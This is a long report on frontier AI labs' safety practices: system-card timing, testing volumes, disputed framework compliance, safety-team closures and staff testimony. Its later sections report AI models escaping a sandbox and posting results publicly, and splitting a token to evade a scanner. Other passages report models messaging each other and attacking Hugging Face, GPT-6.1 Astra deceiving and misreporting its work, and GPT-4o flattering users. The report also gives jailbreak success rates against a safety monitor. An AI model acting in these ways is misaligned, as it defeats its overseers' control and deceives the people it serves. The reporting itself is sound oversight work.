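| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Dangerous-capability tests on near-final versions | — | On release |
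| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | — | — | 22 days late, and incomplete |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | — | — | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | METR, with limited access | On release |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | — | — | Six weeks late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 3,526 hours of attacks on its safeguards | US and British government institutes | On release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | — | — | On release |
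| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | — | — | Published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Limited preview before public release | US government | Published |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | — | — | Published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | — | — | Published, about 28,000 words |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | — | — | Published |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | October 2026 | — | — | Dated 7 October |

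Three of the four worst entries for publication fall between March and July 2025 and involve three different companies, so the dates don't show a simple decline. OpenAI defended the lack of a report for GPT-4.1 by saying that the model wasn't a frontier model. That is a fair reading of the 2023 White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier.

The gaps in the testing column are a bigger problem. Outsiders can check the date on a system card, but they usually learn how long the tests took only if a tester or the company tells them. The few available figures also measure different things, so nobody can use them to establish a reliable trend from GPT-4 to GPT-6.

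A model card published on time can also show that a model missed its developer's own safety limit. In August 2025, xAI adopted a framework that limited releases to models that lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that take actions by themselves, as coding models do. Unless the framework exempted coding models, the release looks like a breach, and it is unusually easy to check because xAI had set a numerical limit.

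### When shorter testing is less testing

If ten people test a model for 24 weeks, eighty people could do the same amount of work in three. If the company automates part of the work, it could test more in the shorter time. But if testers need a week to find a problem, engineers a week to fix it, and testers another week to check the fix, three weeks allow only one round of repairs and 24 weeks allow eight, however many people the company hires. Laboratory trials with volunteers take months in any case.

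Frequent releases also make long tests harder to fit in. Free Systems lists eight OpenAI models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about one every eight weeks. If OpenAI had tested each for six months, it would have been testing about three at once. Successive models are often similar, though, so a company can reuse much of what it learned from testing the last one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether attackers could get past the coding model's Safety Reasoner, a second AI model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. In December 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI had testers attack the system for 3,526 hours, equivalent to 88 people working full-time for a week. The testers used earlier models in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI thought switching to the new model probably wouldn't change the results much.

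OpenAI had also expanded its own cybersecurity tests with almost every major release since o3. By February 2026 it used three kinds: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that a model had to break into from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI acknowledged that even the simulated networks were easier to break into than well-defended real ones, because nobody was watching the simulated networks for intruders.

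The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both got early access to the model, and the American testers used it to find new bugs in real software. The Future of Life Institute's July *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its range of outside testers.

So the volume of testing grew in at least one area, but the findings were less reassuring. In one campaign, testers found six jailbreaks that worked on all six forbidden requests they were given, and 14 more that worked on at least four. In the other, they found 132 cases that the Safety Reasoner should have blocked but didn't. The British institute needed only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each.

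OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to fix the gaps. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that it would still monitor the accounts of people who used them. That may be right, since the Safety Reasoner was only one of several safeguards. But in this case OpenAI found more problems through more testing and didn't gain any time to fix them before release.

Testing has therefore meaningfully shrunk if a company stops running certain kinds of test, releases models with more known problems unfixed, or keeps finding faults after release that its older methods would have caught. The missing fine-tuned tests of 2024 and early 2025 are an example of the first. To judge the other two, outsiders would need a company to publish, for every model, when each test began, which version it covered and which problems remained unfixed.

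Longer system cards help a little. The GPT-6 Astra card would take most people nearly two hours to read, and the October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has separate sections on whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and deceive users. But a long card can also make an important admission easy to miss, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that tests still influence release decisions. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding product, but cancelled the launch after the model failed its safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive, and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said it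 "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task. OpenAI made the decision shortly before its developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April it wrote in a blog post that it tested its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities "prior to their release". Newsio reports that Google later deleted those four words. Google published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results of the dangerous-capability tests on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

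Google told TechCrunch that April that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow once the model was generally available. But anyone could already use the model for free, and calling it experimental did not make it less dangerous to the public.

In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, set deadlines for its safety reports, and name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute.

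The lawmakers' requests reveal a weakness in their case. The Seoul text calls for openness about testing but sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late card still counted. It is safer to say that Google met the promise late than that it broke it. The deleted words raise the separate question of whether Google had finished the tests before people started using the model, and the card's date doesn't answer it. A similar delay could now violate California's SB 53.

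There is some evidence of commercial pressure. In February 2025, a month before the release, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that they had to "turbocharge" their efforts. He complained that the company's products had too many filters and wrote, "We can't keep building nanny products." He also wanted faster testing, but he seems to have meant trying out research ideas rather than checking for danger. The memo shows the attitude the leadership wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone delayed the card because of it.

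A similar dispute followed a year later, when Google updated Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations when performance increased materially. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that the company had done extra safety tests.

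A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That would explain the jump in performance, but Google has not confirmed it, and a model can also score much higher if it runs for longer on each problem.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later, after users posted examples of ChatGPT praising almost anything they wrote. The company said such replies raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

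OpenAI explained the failure in unusual detail that May. It trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer so that the model learns to give better ones. For this update it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the effect of the signals that had limited flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery. The results of its automated tests and of a trial with a small share of users looked good.

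Some expert testers had noticed that the model "'felt' slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It said it should have paid more attention to the testers, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI broke no written commitment, since its framework did not cover flattery. The episode is still evidence about the effects of growth, because customers' ratings misled the company. A bank may reward a lab for fixing a model that invents figures, but millions of people gave higher ratings to a model that told them what they wanted to hear. Human testers also noticed something that the faster automated tests missed, which suggests a limit to how far automation can replace them. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI learned from this,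 though by then it had tests designed to measure deception.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

The third dispute matters most legally because it concerns a rule that was in force on the day of release. Sam Altman announced in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

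Under the 2025 framework, a High rating in cybersecurity called for protections against the model misbehaving during large-scale use inside OpenAI. OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards for that rating. Much later in the card, it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after the fact, which would not be good enough for the formal safeguards report the framework describes.

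OpenAI held that it didn't need that report. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant the protections to apply only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgment.

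The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied and that the model had been through its full testing process. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

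Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the case "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may write its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release, but it published its interpretation with the model that the rule would have affected.

That timing is the strongest point against OpenAI, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's other rules if it explains an exception only when it needs one. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and it is reasonable to worry less about a model that can't act alone for long. It remains undecided whether OpenAI broke the law, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

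The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked alone for days. Johnston asked in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) where the safeguards were now that OpenAI clearly had a model with long-range autonomy. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about its ratings, but promised a technical report. The attack shows that the danger was real and that OpenAI reached it within six months, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra protections in February, because more capable models carried out the attack.

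### Models at work before release

Every testing period in the table ends on the day of public release. By then, the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks or months, with access to code and computers that customers can't reach. If the company tests for dangerous capabilities only just before release, the results come too late to guide this earlier internal use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes some behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal messages. Instead, it spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted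 them publicly on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions rather than each action alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then let staff use the model again. It argues that tests can never match real use perfectly, so a company should start with limited, monitored access and expand from there. The Decoder quotes METR making a related point, that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

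This is a sensible way to find faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if the monitoring covers everything the model does. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. After the Hugging Face attack, it extended monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its most capable models. The system is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work.

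The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving many staff access. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as breaking into another company's systems, and improve security throughout development. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at such a law and lobbied against SB 53. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says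 the new duties might shield large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford them, but that the protections might also be necessary. The proposal would not require a company to finish testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its own staff used it.

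## Organisational records: safety teams and the resources promised to them

Testing and monitoring need staff and computing power. A company can cut either without changing its framework or delaying a system card, and outsiders seldom hear about it because the labs publish very little about their internal budgets. The main exception is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a specific share of its compute to one safety problem.

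### The promise of 20%

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which would work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The usual methods for making a model behave depend on humans judging its answers, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once models became too clever for humans to supervise. Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team, which had four years to find a solution. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the rest of the problem.

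OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" towards this work over the following four years. One member or associate of the team later told Fortune that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. It could have meant any of these:

- 2,000 chips for the whole four years, or 8,000 chip-years of work.
- 500 chips for the whole four years, or 2,000 chip-years.
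- 100 chips for each of the first three years and 1,700 in the last, which is also 2,000 chip-years.

With the last of these, the team could have had 1% of the chips for years while OpenAI remained on schedule.

OpenAI also based the 20% on the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is close to what OpenAI had secured that July, 20% of it would be about 2% of the 2025 total. The promise was hardest to keep in its first year, when chips were scarce and ChatGPT needed them too.

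### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got anything close to that share. Six anonymous sources who knew the team's work said it received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

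The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's shortage of compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI once Altman returned. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean the board crisis doesn't fully explain it.

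Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He urged the remaining staff to change the culture and to act with the "gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating their work more deeply into its other research.

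### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the 20%. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted close feedback and rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models already in development than on theories about controlling much stronger ones. This is a reasonable argument about research strategy, but it doesn't explain why the team OpenAI had set up to study those stronger models couldn't get the chips.

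OpenAI gave its fullest answer that summer, after US senators asked whether it would honour the promise. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and had always meant this to cover work across the company rather than one team.

The original announcement partly supports that. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet and also expected "many teams to contribute", so Fortune's sources could have been right about their own team's compute without knowing the company's total. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. If it now counts that product work towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

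The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI hasn't published an account of what it has spent so far. It might already have spent more than it originally promised. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was putting "significantly more compute resources" into monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI is much larger than it was in 2023, so that could be a lot of compute. But monitoring today's models is different from the long-term research it had promised to fund.

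On the public evidence, OpenAI failed to give the team what its members reasonably expected, and later broadened the promise. A breach is harder to prove because OpenAI never specified a yearly amount. The evidence that the team was short of chips is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, but Leike supported their account under his own name, and OpenAI has released no figures that contradict it. OpenAI plausibly used the chips it refused the team for its products, but this is only an inference because nobody has shown where they went.

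### Two smaller teams close

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, estimated that their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate covered only people working on the long-term risks of AGI, not everyone who tested or filtered models.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised the company on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for more capable AI. OpenAI moved the team's economic research under a new chief economist and spread the other staff among existing teams. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in court in May 2026 that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Piedmont Exedra quotes her as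 saying that without such work it would be "difficult to achieve the mission". Campbell also said the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but Bloomberg and Fortune reported its end in May 2024, within days of Leike's departure, so the earlier date is more likely.

In September 2024, shortly before it closed AGI Readiness, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI described this to TechCrunch as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

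These closures matter less for OpenAI's written commitments than the end of Superalignment did. Neither team ran the tests required by the Preparedness Framework or could block a release. But OpenAI did lose people whose job was to ask whether the company as a whole was going in the right direction, rather than whether a particular model was safe enough to sell.

### Safety moves into research

The larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Zeff's report for WIRED. Glaese, who already led alignment research, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

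Chen's memo is some of the most direct evidence that OpenAI's pace affected how it organised safety. He wrote that the company was training models much faster, that release cycles "have come down greatly in turn", and that it therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

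OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that week and said that the model showed some worrying kinds of misbehaviour compared with earlier ones. This gave it a good reason to involve safety researchers in training, but it was also an awkward time to lose the head of safety systems, whose work had included tests for dangerous capabilities. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

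In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a wider change of leadership as Brockman sought a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. The chief revenue officer and several other executives with no safety role left too, so the departures alone don't suggest that OpenAI was singling out safety. Axios also cited a WIRED report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization".

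### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, less than two weeks after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

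An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI had hired Scandinaro as head of preparedness earlier that year.

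OpenAI's denial deserves more weight than a general assurance would, because it named the executive in charge and listed three subjects that match the three risks tracked by its 2025 framework, so each risk has someone responsible for it. The work also continued, since OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra roughly a week after the reported closure. The Next Web later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article about the closure.

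However, the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) points out that the two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. People in different teams now handle different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts still differ on whether those people form a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, and that its Safety Advisory Group still reviews the evidence on every tracked risk before a release.

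Specialist teams could still miss a danger that combines several abilities. For example, OpenAI's disputed rule for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether a model had both strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods. A cybersecurity team could assess the cyber skills well but have no good test for the model's ability to work alone.

| OpenAI team | Set up | What happened | Known size |
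|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Disbanded in May 2024 | About 25 at the end |
| AGI Readiness | — | Disbanded in October 2024 | — |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Disbanded in early 2026 | 7 |
| Safety systems | — | Placed under the vice president of research and safety in July 2026 | — |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | — |

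### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google reorganised earlier, merging Google Brain with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the new unit would speed up progress and help the company build more capable systems more safely. The merger did not close a safety team. Staff on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. They did not give a headcount, but the figures show that a lab's safety team can grow while the lab becomes more commercial.

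Google's approach to publishing research changed more clearly. According to The Washington Post, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers thought it was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad beside its rivals. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

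Google's publication rules broke no safety commitment, because the company hadn't promised to publish everything, but they make it harder for outsiders to check what it knows about its models. Some secrecy can prevent misuse, as OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter, but delaying publication to keep an idea from competitors protects the company's business.

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had published openly since 2013. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI, and Meta later put the two groups in the same division. CNBC reported in May 2025 that the product group had taken priority over FAIR. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a newer group building its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, left soon afterwards.

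FAIR was a research lab with no special power over releases, so its decline is better evidence of a turn towards products than of weaker safety. Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team in November 2023 bears more directly on safety. The company moved most of the team's members into its generative AI product group. Meta said that it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the move would help it scale up this work. OpenAI later gave much the same reason for its own team mergers.

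Anthropic, by contrast, added safety teams. Leike joined within two weeks of leaving OpenAI and started a group with a similar research programme. The company also built separate teams to study models' internal workings, test them for dangerous capabilities, run safeguards and measure their effects on society. But it doesn't publish how many safety staff it has in total or how much compute they get. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the team studying social effects had nine people, at a company of more than 2,000. One team may not be representative of the others, but its size shows why a claim that safety teams are growing is weak without a comparison with the rest of the company.

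Anthropic's structure also weakens the idea that a careful lab must keep safety separate from research. Leike reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who from October 2024 was also the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of Anthropic's safety policy. Critics who object to OpenAI putting Glaese over both research and safety should object to this arrangement too.

### An independent voice or more influence

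People who want a separate safety team worry mostly about how disagreements get settled. If a safety team wants two more weeks and a research team wants to launch, separate managers can take the argument to the chief executive. If both teams report to one person, that person can settle it before anyone more senior hears about it. An executive who is also responsible for producing strong models quickly has an obvious reason to favour the launch.

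A separate safety team can still be ignored. The Superalignment team had its own name, a famous leader in Sutskever and a public promise of resources, but other executives controlled its chips. Once Sutskever lost his influence, the team had little bargaining power left. A separate team needs either a budget that those competing with it for compute can't cut or a required role in some decision.

The argument for merging is that safety researchers can do more if they help build a model than if they inspect it at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, is a good example, because testers noticed the problem only after the company had trained the model on users' ratings. A safety researcher who had helped choose the training signals might have objected months earlier, when they would have been easy to change.

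The Hugging Face attack also provides some evidence for this argument. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw models leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the models were communicating again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's servers. All this began before Chen announced the merger, so a serious warning had failed to reach the right people under the older structure. Better communication between separate teams might have worked just as well as a merger, though, and OpenAI didn't identify the team that saw the early signs.

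Since the merger, OpenAI has slowed work on Astra and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions suggest that safety staff still have influence, but they came just after a public disaster, when the company would probably have become more cautious under almost any structure. They therefore can't show that the merger caused the caution. A better test will come when a profitable model has a less obvious fault and nobody outside the company is watching.

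The number of blocked releases wouldn't be enough to settle the matter, because a merged team is supposed to fix problems before they become a reason to block anything. It would help more to know how often safety staff asked for time, chips or changes to a model, and how often they got them. The labs could publish most of these figures without giving away technical secrets:

| Figure | Why it matters | What is public |
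|---|---|---|
| Compute used for safety research, as a share of the total | Would show whether OpenAI kept its promise, and whether safety work grows with the company | No yearly totals from any of the four companies |
| Requests for safety compute, and how many were refused | Would show who wins when chips are scarce | Anonymous accounts of one OpenAI team in 2023 and 2024 |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff, using one definition over time | Would separate real growth from new team names | Scattered counts for single teams |
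| Requests to delay or change a model, and the results | Would show whether merged teams have more influence | A few cases, such as GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Who can stop a release | Would show whether safety staff can do more than advise | Formal powers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly belong to executives and boards |

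## Testimony: what current and former staff say

The labs publish almost nothing about how often safety staff get the time or chips they ask for, so outsiders depend heavily on people who have worked there. Dozens have spoken since 2024. Most agree that competition and money put pressure on safety work, but far fewer describe a particular decision they witnessed.

| Account | People | Named? | What they had seen |
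|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | 13 | 7 of them | Work at OpenAI (11) or Google DeepMind (2) |
| Interviews with CNBC, May 2025 | More than a dozen | Some | Some had worked at the companies they described |
| Evidence in Musk's lawsuit, 2025 and 2026 | 3 discussed here | Yes | Work at OpenAI |
| Zoë Hitzig's essay, February 2026 | 1 | Yes | Two years as a researcher at OpenAI |
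| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | 1 | Yes | Three years at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Letter from dismissed OpenAI staff, October 2026 | 3 | Yes | Safety work, including the Hugging Face investigation |
| Interviews with Fortune, November 2026 | 5 | No | Three had worked at Anthropic |
| Interviews with Axios, November 2026 | More than two dozen | No | Debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI |

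### The "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. The company then dropped the terms.

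On 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and support open debate. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts and that many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

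The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter all withheld their names. That fits their complaint about retaliation, but it means readers can't judge what they were in a position to know. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers gave few details of the recklessness they alleged, perhaps because they were still bound by confidentiality agreements. The letter contains little about any model or launch, but the contract terms that prompted it are a good reason not to read much into the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024.

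### Two resignations

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Explaining her decision in an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, but she feared OpenAI would eventually break its own rules on advertisements because it would have a strong financial reason to do so. The rules required advertisements to be clearly labelled and not to influence the chatbot's answers, and she expected the first ones to comply.

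Hitzig had seen OpenAI's approach to pricing and early safety policy firsthand, but her main claim was a prediction about privacy and manipulation, which the company's Preparedness Framework did not cover by then. Her argument still applies to safety frameworks because it is another version of the time-inconsistency problem.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September drew far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

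He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his direct knowledge of the company was limited. He must have spent most of his three years at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

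*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under but did not call it fake, though some retellings made his complaint sound like an accusation of fraud. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. Coxon is a useful witness on how researchers justify the race to themselves, but he doesn't provide an example of Anthropic breaking a promise.

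### Sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit

Witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, risk a perjury charge if they lie. Opposing lawyers can also ask them how they know something, and Ilya Sutskever's answers were revealing.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked it with the other people involved. He had fully believed her, but accepted in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand. More junior staff probably knew even less about how Altman made decisions, since one of OpenAI's most senior scientists had to rely on someone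 else's account of him.

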